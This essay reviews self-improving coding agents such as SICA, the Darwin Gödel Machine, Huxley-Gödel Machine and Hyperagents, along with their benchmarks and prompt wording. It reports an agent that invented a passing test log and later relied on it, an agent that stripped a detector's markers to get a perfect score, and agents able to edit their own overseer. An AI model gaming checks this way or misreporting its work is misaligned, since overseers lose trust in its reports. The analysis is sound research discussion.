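The often-quoted rise from 17% to 53% compares the original with the highest of the 15 later scores, on only 50 problems. The improvement is still too large to be mostly luck, since the first four versions averaged about 18% on SWE-bench Verified and the last seven about 45%. The final score is low by current standards. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists several later systems above 70%, including Live-SWE-agent, which scored 70.6% before it wrote any tools for itself.

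SICA's version 13 solved only 27% of the SWE-bench problems, down from 44% for version 12, and did worse on most of the other measures too. SICA could recover without predicting that the thirteenth edit would be harmful, because its outer loop always uses the best version so far. An earlier agent, rather than version 13, therefore wrote version 14, which reached 53%.

This was also a single run, and the developers have found that runs vary. The project's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, lists reducing this variation as future work and notes that early features often influence later ones.

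SICA's edits, such as a symbolic calculator and a sub-agent for checking geometry, made little difference on harder reasoning problems. Robeyns and colleagues tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The original agent averaged 76% across the two. On its own at high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini, which SICA used as its reasoning sub-agent, scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond. SICA often just passed the question to o3-mini, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added components interrupted reasoning that would have gone better without them. They call this "Agent Framework Saturation", and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as a critical negative result. The result fits the earlier argument that a frozen model limits what edits to the scaffold can achieve.

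Robeyns and colleagues hoped that improvements in coding would help the agent make later edits, so that the gains would compound. The run doesn't show whether this happened, because it wasn't compared with one in which the agent making the edits stayed fixed.

### Its own code and its own running code

Robeyns and colleagues describe SICA as editing itself. However, according to Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, the self-improvement prompt asks the model to "make the coding agent system better at writing code", a phrase that does not identify the system as the model's own. The task also goes through the same main agent that handles benchmark problems, under the heading "Here is the problem you have been asked to solve".

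The word "own" does appear in the prompt for another part of the system, the overseer. The overseer is a language model that checks on the agent as it works, every 30 seconds by default. It receives a summary of the agent's messages, tool calls and sub-agents, and checks whether the agent is stuck in a loop or has drifted from its task. It can send the agent a message or, after at least one warning, cancel its work. The overseer is part of the codebase that SICA edits, so one version of the agent can change how the overseer monitors the next.

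The overseer's prompt tells it to intervene immediately if the agent is working "on its own code" and tries to test a new tool directly, "using its own running code". The overseer must tell the agent to start the new version as a separate process or write a test script. A direct test would not work because the running agent loaded its tools before the editing began. If it adds a better editor to the files, the running process still has only the old one.

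An agent that takes the idea of self-editing too literally could reason, "I am this code, I have just given it a new tool, so I have a new tool." That is correct in Gödel Agent, where a monkey patch changes the running process, but in SICA the new tool isn't available until the outer loop starts the next version. SICA therefore has to distinguish the running program from the program in the folder, and the belief "that code is me" would blur the distinction.

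In one logged self-improvement round, a sub-agent checking a new feature treated the edited agent as a separate program throughout. Another sub-agent had already written and tested the feature, and the second tried to check it by launching the edited agent. The command failed after two minutes, so the second sub-agent wrote a script that tested the feature directly, and the test passed.

If SICA's prompt said "yourself" instead of "the coding agent system", the model might treat difficulties in its current work as evidence about the code it is editing. The original agent, which had to overwrite a long file to change one line, might infer that the code in its folder was causing the problem. But the archive already records slow and expensive file edits on the benchmarks, and an agent that reads those records can reach the same conclusion. A possible drawback of the new wording is that more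 agents could try to use tools they had written but not yet loaded.

### Has anyone compared the wordings?

Neither team tested this, and there seems to be no published experiment that changes only "you" to "the agent" in a self-editing prompt. Some recent experiments come close. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), a model rewrites its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. The experiment's three modes use the same tools and procedure but have different goals, built around happiness, improvement and freedom. In the improvement mode, the model has to "create a better version of yourself" and decide for itself what "better" means. The experiment compares goals, so it can't isolate the effect of "yourself".

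*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which a coding agent repeatedly improves a program that solves a set task. The runs use the same model and task and differ only in a list of values in the instruction file. As the title indicates, the values affected what the agents built. A few sentences in a prompt can therefore change the course of self-improvement, though a change of pronoun, unlike a change of values, need not give an agent different aims.

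In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the prompt for a "Focused Self-Modification Task" includes a third-person instruction not to "broadly redesign the agent". Systems like this one and SICA suggest that a coding agent can edit its scaffold without being told that the scaffold is its own, but they don't show whether telling it would help.

A relabelling test on SICA would be affordable. Researchers could give the original agent the same folder and archive each time, but call the code "the coding agent system" in half the trials and "your own code" in the other half. The 15-round run cost roughly $470 per round, including the benchmarks, so 20 trials with each wording would cost about $19,000.

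## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that edits its own repository

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the fixed-modifier comparison that SICA lacked, using a similar system that also edits its own repository. When the starting agent did all the editing, the system still achieved roughly 60% of the full system's gains.

The "Darwin" in the name refers to the system's archive of past agents, which branches like a family tree because any agent in it can produce further versions.

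### From parent to child

The first agent in the archive is deliberately simple. It consists of a frozen language model with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole. Each of the 80 iterations then produces one new agent:

1. The outer loop selects a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's logs, typically from a task it failed, and proposes an improvement.
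3. The parent implements the proposal in a copy of its own code.
4. The outer loop tests this child and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

In step 1, stronger agents are more likely to become parents, and so are agents with few children. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a reanalysis of the system's logs, gives an agent's chance of selection as proportional to

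```
σ( 10 · (s − 0.5) ) / (1 + c)
```

where s is the agent's score as a fraction, c is its number of children and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20% gets 0.047, so the outer loop picks it about a tenth as often. Once the stronger agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely.

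Every agent keeps some chance of being chosen as a parent, which turned out to be useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A loop that always builds on the best agent so far, as SICA's does, would not have built on either.

Testing is expensive, so the outer loop does it in stages. Every child attempts 10 tasks, and promising ones attempt 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.

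A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't outperform its parent. It needs the ability to edit because an agent without it can't solve tasks or produce children. If an edit breaks the child, the outer loop discards it and still has the parent.

The agents cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. In the public repository for *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the entry point for the outer loop is in `DGM_outer.py`, and the starting agent's main code is in `coding_agent.py`.

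### An issue for "a software engineer"

Zhang and colleagues describe each parent as analysing its own logs and proposing its next feature. In the implementation, o1 does this, while the agent that makes the edit runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt for o1 refers to "the coding agent" in the third person and calls for a general improvement, not a fix for the one failed task. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, o1 also receives the results of hidden tests.

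It then writes the proposal as a GitHub issue, the format programmers use to report a bug or request a feature. The issue must be clear enough for "a software engineer" to implement.

The parent gets this issue in the same prompt template as a SWE-bench task. The template begins "I have uploaded a Python code repository" and includes the folder's name and a request for help with the problem that follows. The folder might contain Django, a web framework, on a benchmark task, but during self-improvement it contains the agent's own code.

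The program does have a `self_improve` switch. In the code that Zhang and colleagues print, the switch changes the task's identifier to `dgm` but not the instruction to the model. Claude could still infer that the run is self-improvement, because the file it is editing contains the sentence that opened its prompt. The model in `improve.py` had the same clue.

The agent implements the feature request it is given but doesn't decide how to improve, so its growing skill affects only how well it implements requests. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the step that generates these instructions is fixed and handcrafted, and makes that step editable too.

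The file-editing tool shows how the cycle works. The starting agent could only view or overwrite an entire file. One edit added the ability to view a range of lines, and a later one replaced the overwrite command with one that swaps one piece of text for another, provided the old text occurs exactly once in the file. As in SICA, only the next version, agent 24 in the archive, could use the new command. Many of the later improvements descend from that agent.

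### Scores and what carried over

The best agent's score on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best human-designed open-source agent with independently checked results scored 51.0% on the same tasks using the same model. Besides the editing tool, the improvements included retrying when a solution changed only test files, summarising conversations that grew too long for the model, and generating several solutions for a model to choose from. These are sensible features that a human engineer might well have added.

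On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark is unsurprising, because the outer loop picked the best of many agents by their scores on only 50 tasks, and chance usually inflates the top score a little.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the best agents with other language models:

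| Benchmark and substitute model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent transferred well to other models, but the Polyglot agent, which the search had tested with o3-mini, gained little more than a percentage point with either Claude model. The starting agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the best agent running on o3-mini, 32.0% to 30.7%, so on this benchmark changing the model raised the score more than 80 iterations of editing did.

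Agents also transferred between benchmarks. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent developed on Polyglot. The gain was smaller when the Polyglot agent was tested on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20.0% to 24.5%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not help write the scaffold that raised its SWE-bench score by 40 points. The edits were useful because of what the files contained, so a model could benefit from them without having written or used them before.

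The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of that seems to have gone to testing, since testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. Testing one on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost about $5.

### Letting the starting agent make every edit

The fixed-modifier comparison changes one line of the system's pseudocode:

```
c = p.modify(p)      # full system: the parent edits its own code
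c = g0.modify(p)     # comparison: the starting agent edits the parent's code
```

Here p is the parent, c is the child and g0 is the starting agent. The archive still grows and the outer loop still selects parents from it, but an improved agent serves only as the target.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a "greedy" version, in which agents edit themselves but the outer loop always picks the best one as the parent, as in SICA. The best scores were:

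| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, unedited | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Agents edit themselves, greedy selection | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The starting agent alone achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot. Most of the improvement therefore required only a simple coding agent, suggestions from o1 and an archive of tested results, without any agent editing itself.

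*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) interprets the same experiment differently. It argues that if a fixed modifier could explain the full result, the version with one should be competitive with the full system, and concludes that it isn't. The remaining gap of 10 or 11 points makes that a fair conclusion. The fixed modifier also made most of its progress early and then slowed down, as one would expect if later edits were harder and needed a better editor.

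The improved agents may have helped by producing fewer broken agents. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did all the editing. Over 80 iterations, that is 41 usable agents instead of 26, which gave the outer loop more candidates to choose from.

Editing its own code did not by itself make an agent more careful. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without the archive, in which the latest working agent always edited itself. Only 32.5% of the resulting agents could edit code, and the system made very little progress on SWE-bench. If an edit made the agent worse at editing, that weaker agent had to make the next edit.

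The gap between the full system and the fixed modifier is also uncertain. The released logs contain only six runs, one for each of three versions on each benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report at most three repeats, on Polyglot. The gap on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50, which could easily be luck. On SWE-bench, the full system's run cost about $22,000 and the fixed modifier's cost about $10,000. Better agents qualify for more tests and tend to use the model more, so some of the extra cost came from the full system's success. Still, the fixed modifier might have found better agents with another $12,000 to spend.

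If the gap is real, it shows the value of an improved modifier. Late in the run, the parent could replace a single line, while the starting agent had to reproduce the whole file to make the same change and could introduce an error at any line. The parent would have had this advantage in any repository, including Django's.

Researchers could test whether editing one's own code adds anything beyond skill by adding a third agent, q, that scores about as well as p and has equally good tools. If `p.modify(p)` produced better children than `q.modify(p)`, the match between modifier and target would matter. Even so, this could happen without the model recognising the code as its own, because an agent's tools might suit files written in the style of its own code.

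### A fake test log and missing markers

Zhang and colleagues noticed that Claude sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text, without running anything, when its prompt had grown very long. In one log, it reported that six unit tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained what each had verified, though none had run. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, adds in its announcement *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

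The log could not have raised the agent's score, because SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code. The behaviour therefore looks more like an error than reward hacking, which is how Sakana AI presents it. After a long series of commands and results, a language model is likely to write another command and result.

The agent did not need to represent itself to produce the invented log. Believing the log afterward was a failure of self-description, because the log was a false record of what the agent had done. The belief "I never ran those tests" would have corrected the record, but so would a scaffold that listed every command the agent had actually executed. An agent reading another agent's invented log could make the same mistake.

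The other incident came from an attempt to fix the first. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations with the new goal of reducing invented tool use. Whenever the scaffold ran a tool, it added special markers to the log. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding such imitation, and up to one more for using tools in every call. The outer loop averaged the points over three tasks.

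Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried methods such as deleting invented results from the model's output. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. The second edit removed the markers that the detector looked for from the logging code, despite instructions not to change them. The model still invented tool use, but the detector could no longer find it.

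This looks like sabotage and may have been, but ordinary tidying could also explain it, as it could when GPT-4 removed the safety restriction in STOP. The edit replaced the markers with a more organised record of each tool call, with a comment to use a "structured format instead of text markers". Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the detector's code from the agent while it was editing. Over 150 attempts, an edit could break the detector by accident, and the outer loop would give it the top score whatever the reason.

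Zhang and colleagues report that cheating was more common when the agent could see the detector's code, which is some evidence that not every such case was an accident. To exploit the detector deliberately, a model would need to know how the scoring worked and that the scoring would apply to the program it was editing. It could know both facts in the third person, without thinking of the program as itself. A contractor who knows how a client's software will be graded has the same information and the same opportunity to cheat.

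Sakana AI says the missing markers were easy to catch because the system keeps a record of every change. The system builds new agents from an archive of old ones, and people can use the same archive to trace what each edit did.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that an agent that solves more tasks will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption and found only weak support for it.

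An agent's score may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. An agent that attempts each problem three times and submits the best solution may score well without writing better tools for its successors. Another agent may score modestly but have a clean, flexible editing tool that its descendants can build on, so they may end up outperforming the first agent's descendants.

Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. (Julian Huxley, the biologist in the system's name, used the concept in the 1950s.) They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity as the expected performance of the best agent that the search will eventually find in its clade. Nobody can observe this in advance, so their system estimates it by pooling the test results so far:

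```
estimate(a) = tests passed by a and its descendants
              / all tests taken by a and its descendants
```

For example, suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and has two children that each pass 3 of 10. Pooling these results gives A an estimate of 36/80, or 45%. Agent B passes only 24 of 60, but each of its two children passes 33 of 60, so its estimate is 90/180, or 50%. B therefore ranks above A as a parent, even though A's own score is higher, at 50% to 40%.

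To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues took each agent in a finished run and found the highest score among its descendants. They then measured how well different predictors correlated with that score, giving more weight to predictions based on more tests:

| System | Predictor | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
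| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Pooled results of descendants | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction. The correlations in the first two rows are low, especially since children inherit most of their parent's code, which should help an agent's score predict its children's scores.

The comparison somewhat favors the pooled estimate. Each row comes from that system's own run, so the predictors were tested on different sets of agents. Without the weighting, the pooled estimate's lead on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.512 against 0.444 and 0.406. It also uses the results of other descendants, although Wang and colleagues removed the branch containing the best one so that the estimate wouldn't include the result it was meant to predict. For an agent with no children yet, only its own score is available.

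The measure also mixes two qualities, since an agent may have strong descendants because it is good at editing or because its code is easy to improve. Every agent in this system edits its own code, so the pooled results can't separate the two.

### How the search uses the estimate

The Huxley-Gödel Machine separates editing from testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs a batch of tests on each new child immediately, even if the child fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead chooses after each step whether to create another agent or run one more test on an existing one. It creates an agent when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This rule allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

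To pick a parent, the outer loop draws a random number for every agent and chooses the agent with the highest number. The numbers tend to fall near each agent's pooled estimate, but they vary more when there have been few tests, so the loop occasionally picks from a little-tested clade even when another has a higher estimate. The random variation shrinks as the budget runs out.

Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of clade-metaproductivity would be enough to implement a Gödel machine in a simplified setting. Such a machine repeatedly chooses between its current program and one proposed rewrite. Because its final program always descends from the one it chose, it can decide by comparing the best outcomes it can expect from the two clades.

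The simplifications remove most of what made Schmidhuber's original problem hard. Only the final agent's performance counts, proofs use none of the budget, and a program can repeat a test from a fresh start, which the original machine never could. The theorem also requires the true expected value, and an average of past test results may be far from it.

Wang and colleagues compared the three systems using newer models and the same starting agent. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 40%. SICA's best agent solved 50.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 56.7%, so each of these best agents solved two more tasks than the one before it. SICA had run into repeated errors less than halfway through its budget. The order was the same on Polyglot, with scores of 25.4%, 27.1% and 30.5%.

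The savings in computing time were larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Some of the savings probably came from running edits and tests in parallel without waiting for each batch to finish, rather than from choosing better parents.

In a longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the best agent improved from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5 mini. Wang and colleagues then tested this agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, after removing the tasks used in the search. It solved 40.1% of the remaining tasks, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, and was about level with SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system, which solved 39.6%. The improvements therefore extended to tasks outside the search.

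### Who knows how good an improver the agent is

An agent in the Huxley-Gödel Machine can edit itself without an estimate of how good it is at self-improvement, because the outer loop keeps track of this. After every test, the loop adds the result to the totals for the agent that took the test and for each of that agent's ancestors. The algorithm then uses those totals to choose the next parent.

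An agent couldn't determine its capacity for self-improvement by inspecting its own code, because that capacity depends on descendants that don't exist yet. It could only make a forecast, and the low correlations suggest that its own test score would be a poor basis for one. The most useful information about this capacity is a third-person record kept outside the agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a successor to this system, uses outside information in another way, improving an agent by comparing its runs with those of a different agent.

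Wang and colleagues did find some agents that seem more reflective. One had added a routine that kept refining its work, so it made several edits after a single instruction. They suggest viewing this agent as "self-motivated", because nobody had told it to continue. One function in the routine, `attempt_error_resolution`, tries to diagnose and fix errors after a test. Its inputs are a folder, the test's output, any error message and the programming language. It would make the same repeated attempts on whatever repository the folder contained.

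## Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

An agent that gets better at coding may also get better at editing its own code, since that is a coding task too. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this overlap. If its agents wrote poems instead, the search could produce better poets that were no better at editing their own code. *Hyperagents*, released in March 2026 and revised in November, tries to remove this dependence by letting the system edit the program that makes the edits. Jenny Zhang, also the first author of *Darwin Gödel Machine*, led the work at Meta.

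Zhang's team puts the editor in the folder it edits, so that it can modify itself. If a second program improved the editor instead, that program would itself be fixed, and improving it would take a third program, and so on.

### A task agent and a meta agent

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work that the outer loop scores, such as judging research papers. The meta agent edits the code of both parts. Initially, the task agent sends the task to a language model in one call and returns the answer, and the meta agent gives a model one instruction, a shell tool and a file editor.

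Each iteration comes down to two steps:

```
child = parent.meta_agent.modify(parent)   # can change either agent
score = test(child.task_agent)
```

The first step produces a patch, a list of file changes. According to Mintlify's *meta agent*, a documentation page that reproduces the code, the model can work on the patch for up to six hours. The outer loop then applies the patch in an isolated container, tests the new task agent and adds the child to an archive. An edit to the meta agent takes effect only if the outer loop later picks the child as a parent.

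The score covers only the task agent, so a child with a much better meta agent and an unchanged task agent scores about the same as its parent. If its descendants do well, its own chance of selection doesn't rise, because selection depends on each agent's own score and number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's pooled estimate for the ancestor would include its descendants' results.

### An instruction that mentions no self

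The starting instruction is "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by the folder's path. It doesn't include the word "you", any mention of an agent or a request for an improvement. The prompt in `improve.py` did include a request for a program that "works better".

The function that builds this prompt also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left. A developer's note on the released code, also titled *Hyperagents*, points out that neither reaches the model. The model can still look for the results with its shell tool, but the instruction doesn't suggest it.

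Zhang's team calls hyperagents "self-referential" and their edits "metacognitive". In psychology, metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, but here a metacognitive edit changes the procedure for making later edits. This is possible because `meta_agent.py` is in the editable folder. Both terms describe how the program is arranged, so they would still apply if the model treated the folder as somebody else's project.

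As in the `improve.py` example, the model has clues about whose code it is. If it opens `meta_agent.py`, it finds the first sentence of its own prompt. Above that is a self-description in the third person, in a comment that Mintlify reproduces: "A meta agent that recursively self-improves."

### What stays outside the boundary

A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and number of model calls. It cannot change the language model, the task data, the evaluator or the total number of iterations. In the main experiments it also cannot change the rule for choosing parents. The model can edit the evaluation code, but according to Mintlify, the system removes those changes before testing the child.

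The outer loop also checks that both agents' files load without errors. This check is weaker than the Darwin Gödel Machine's requirement that a child can still edit code, because a damaged meta agent could load normally and fail only when it tried to make an edit.

In a side experiment, Zhang's team let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as a random choice. Every run soon arrived at some version of a textbook method that favours high scorers but gives a bonus to agents with few children. Hyperagents that could rewrite the rule had a median test score of 0.491, averaged over two tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

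### Scores that start from a format error

The main experiments used two tasks outside software repair. In paper review, the task agent reads an AI paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns by trial and error. The training task was to make the robot walk forward, and the final test was to make it raise its torso as high as possible.

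Zhang's team ran each version five times, for 100 iterations per run. These are the median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Starting meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
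| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The starting task agent scored 0.0 on paper review because the evaluator accepts only certain answers and the agent's prompt doesn't specify them. The score therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't judge papers. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, which suggests that about half the papers had actually been accepted and that a program that always printed "accept" would score roughly 0.5. On that basis, a single line of code could account for most of the rise to 0.710, with better judgement accounting for the last 0.2 or so.

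That makes the second row rather surprising. The starting meta agent ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is good at programming, and had 100 attempts per run. Yet in at least three of the five runs, the agent chosen for the final test still scored zero, probably because the meta agent's instruction included neither a goal nor the test results. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed modifier at least had o1's suggestions to work from.

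The fixed-modifier comparison shows a much clearer benefit from improved editors here than it did for the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because the first editor was so poorly informed. For the version in the fourth row, engineers rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instruction step to describe each new task and supply the relevant logs. The full system scored higher than this version, but not significantly. Editing the procedure seems to have recovered roughly what an engineer could have supplied, which is still useful if no engineer has to do it for each new task.

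In coding, where skill at the task and skill at editing overlap, making the improvement procedure editable brought no clear advantage. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the system's score rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280), a gain about as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

### Testing the editor on a different task

A higher task score doesn't show directly that the meta agent has improved. Zhang's team therefore defined a measure of editing skill, improvement@k, or imp@k:

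```
imp@k = test score of the best task agent after k edits
        − test score of the starting task agent
```

The same meta agent makes all k edits, and a separate set of validation tasks determines which edited version counts as best. If a task agent starts at 0.20 and the best of 50 versions scores 0.45, the meta agent's imp@50 is 0.25.

The new task was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, scored by the share of grades that match an expert's. The team took one hyperagent from each of five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards, choosing those whose descendants had improved on them the most. When comparing gains, they multiplied each descendant's gain by 0.6 for every generation between it and the hyperagent, so a gain of 0.10 counted as 0.06 for a child and 0.036 for a grandchild.

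They then separated the two halves of each hyperagent by going through its ancestors' patches and deleting every change to one half:

| What they transferred | Median imp@50 | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
| Task agent alone | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
| Meta agent alone | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
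| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. The starting score was again 0.0 because of the answer format, so part of the gain comes from fixing the format. One of the evolved grading prompts includes an estimate that about 35% of solutions deserve full marks, so a grader that gave every solution full marks would score about 0.35. The transferred meta agents scored much higher than that in every run.

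The third row is the paper's most informative result on self-representation. The transferred meta agent worked on the original task agent, which contained none of the edits from the earlier runs. Zhang's team also restored the meta agent before every iteration, so any change it made to its own code had no effect on the next edit. Throughout the test, the program being scored was therefore different from the one making the edits. The meta agent had learned its skill in a system that edits itself, but the skill worked about as well on a program it had no history with. If the skill had been mainly knowledge of the meta agent's own code, it would have been of little use here.

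The result shows that the benefit didn't require the meta agent to keep rewriting itself or to be the program under test. However, this was not a relabelling test, because the team did not vary what the model was told about whose code it was. The folder still contained the meta agent's files, and the model might have regarded everything in it as its own.

Allowing further self-editing added little. After 200 iterations in which the meta agent could change, runs started from transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and runs started from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680), which was not a significant difference. A transferred meta agent that never changed had already reached about 0.620 in 50 iterations, so the main advantage of transfer was probably speed. Zhang's team reports that progress levels off within a few hundred iterations and does not claim to have shown self-accelerating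 improvement.

An outside test found less consistent gains. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Hyperagents and two other systems on six games. Hyperagents improved on new instances of five of the games. Its improved agents performed better in five of eight cases when tested on games that mainly required a different ability, such as reasoning instead of planning. Of the 915 changes the three systems kept, none altered the improver or the improvement process.

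Making the meta agent editable therefore does not guarantee that a system will edit it. The test may have discouraged such edits, because Xu and colleagues scored each proposed version on the game it had just played. A better way of making future edits would not have raised that score.

### A performance tracker and a set of notes

Zhang's team attributes the transfer partly to record-keeping that the hyperagents added to themselves. One hyperagent wrote a performance tracker that stores each generation's number, task, score and time. The tracker also calculates a trend by subtracting the average of the previous five scores from the average of the latest five.

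Another addition was a memory file where successive versions of the meta agent leave notes. In one note, the meta agent compared two generations on paper review. Generation 55 was right 63% of the time but accepted only a quarter of the papers, while generation 64 was right 61% of the time and was more balanced. The note ends, "Need to combine gen55's critical reasoning with gen64's balance." According to a later entry, generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy dropped to 52%. The meta agent attributed this to an overcorrection in generation 65, and in the next entry it described a stricter prompt and set a target of 62–64% accuracy.

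These records are clearly self-description, and the meta agent uses them to choose its next edit. They can also be wrong. One summary lists 53% as generation 64's rejection rate, but the memory file lists it as the acceptance rate, and the other figures fit the memory file.

The published notes refer to agents by number, but I don't see any place where the agent writing them identifies its own generation. The sentence about what the system needs to do has no subject. The closest thing to "I" is the label "Latest" on the results for generation 66, because what it refers to depends on when it was written. A later meta agent that read the label without checking the timestamp could mistake an old result for a current one.

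The notes have some features of a self-concept, since they persist from one model call to the next and include aims for later versions. But those aims concern the accuracy of a paper reviewer, and the excerpts contain nothing about what kind of agent the system should remain or which edits it should refuse.

The prompts that the hyperagents wrote for themselves come closer. One begins, "You are a meta agent tasked with improving the agent system." This gives the model a role without specifying that the system includes the meta agent. Another prompt recommends fundamental changes when more than five iterations remain and cautious ones when two or fewer remain. It includes the sentence "You have few iterations remaining", but each iteration is a new series of model calls and may use a different version of the meta agent. The "you" therefore refers to a sequence of editors, as it would if a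 project manager gave the same advice to a changing team of contractors.

As Zhang's team stresses, nobody asked for these features. But the starting function already received the location of the test results and the number of remaining iterations, and two of the additions just use this information. The team didn't measure how much the tracker or the notes helped. They could delete each one from a transferred meta agent and measure the agent's imp@50 again.

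### Forecasting what an edit will do

The notes describe the effects of past edits. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) extends Hyperagents with a program that predicts the effects of the next edit. The program gives a language model the current agent, a proposed patch and the records of earlier edits, and the model estimates how the edited agent would do on each task. The forecast distinguishes wrong answers from missing ones because they get the same score but need different repairs. If the predicted score is lower than the parent's, the meta agent receives the forecast and revises the patch once. The outer loop then tests the edited agent regardless of the forecast.

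On 166 coding tasks that the search had not used, the median gain with the forecaster was 13.25 percentage points, compared with 5.42 for Hyperagents alone. Xie and colleagues also measured how high the best score was over the course of each run. By that measure, the forecaster's advantage was 46% with the same number of iterations but only 10.9% with the same number of tokens, since forecasts also use tokens.

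This forecaster makes the kind of prediction Everitt and colleagues called for, but for every agent in the archive. The meta agents edit it using the errors in its past forecasts, and the outer loop adopts a new version only if that version predicts later results better. Xie and colleagues took a forecaster that had learned from paper review and robot rewards and used it for mathematics grading, without bringing along the agents it had learned from. It still improved the search more than a new forecaster did, so at least some of what it had learned was about edits in general.

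## Scaffolds that edit themselves in 2026, and whether it helps to be one's own optimizer

A language model that edits the scaffold it runs in could have three advantages over an outside editor. It is the same model as the solver and has the same tendencies, so it may write tools that suit them. It can usually read records of the solver's failures. It may also identify the records and the scaffold as its own. Researchers can separate these advantages, since an outside model can read the same records, and a model can edit its own scaffold without identifying it as its own.

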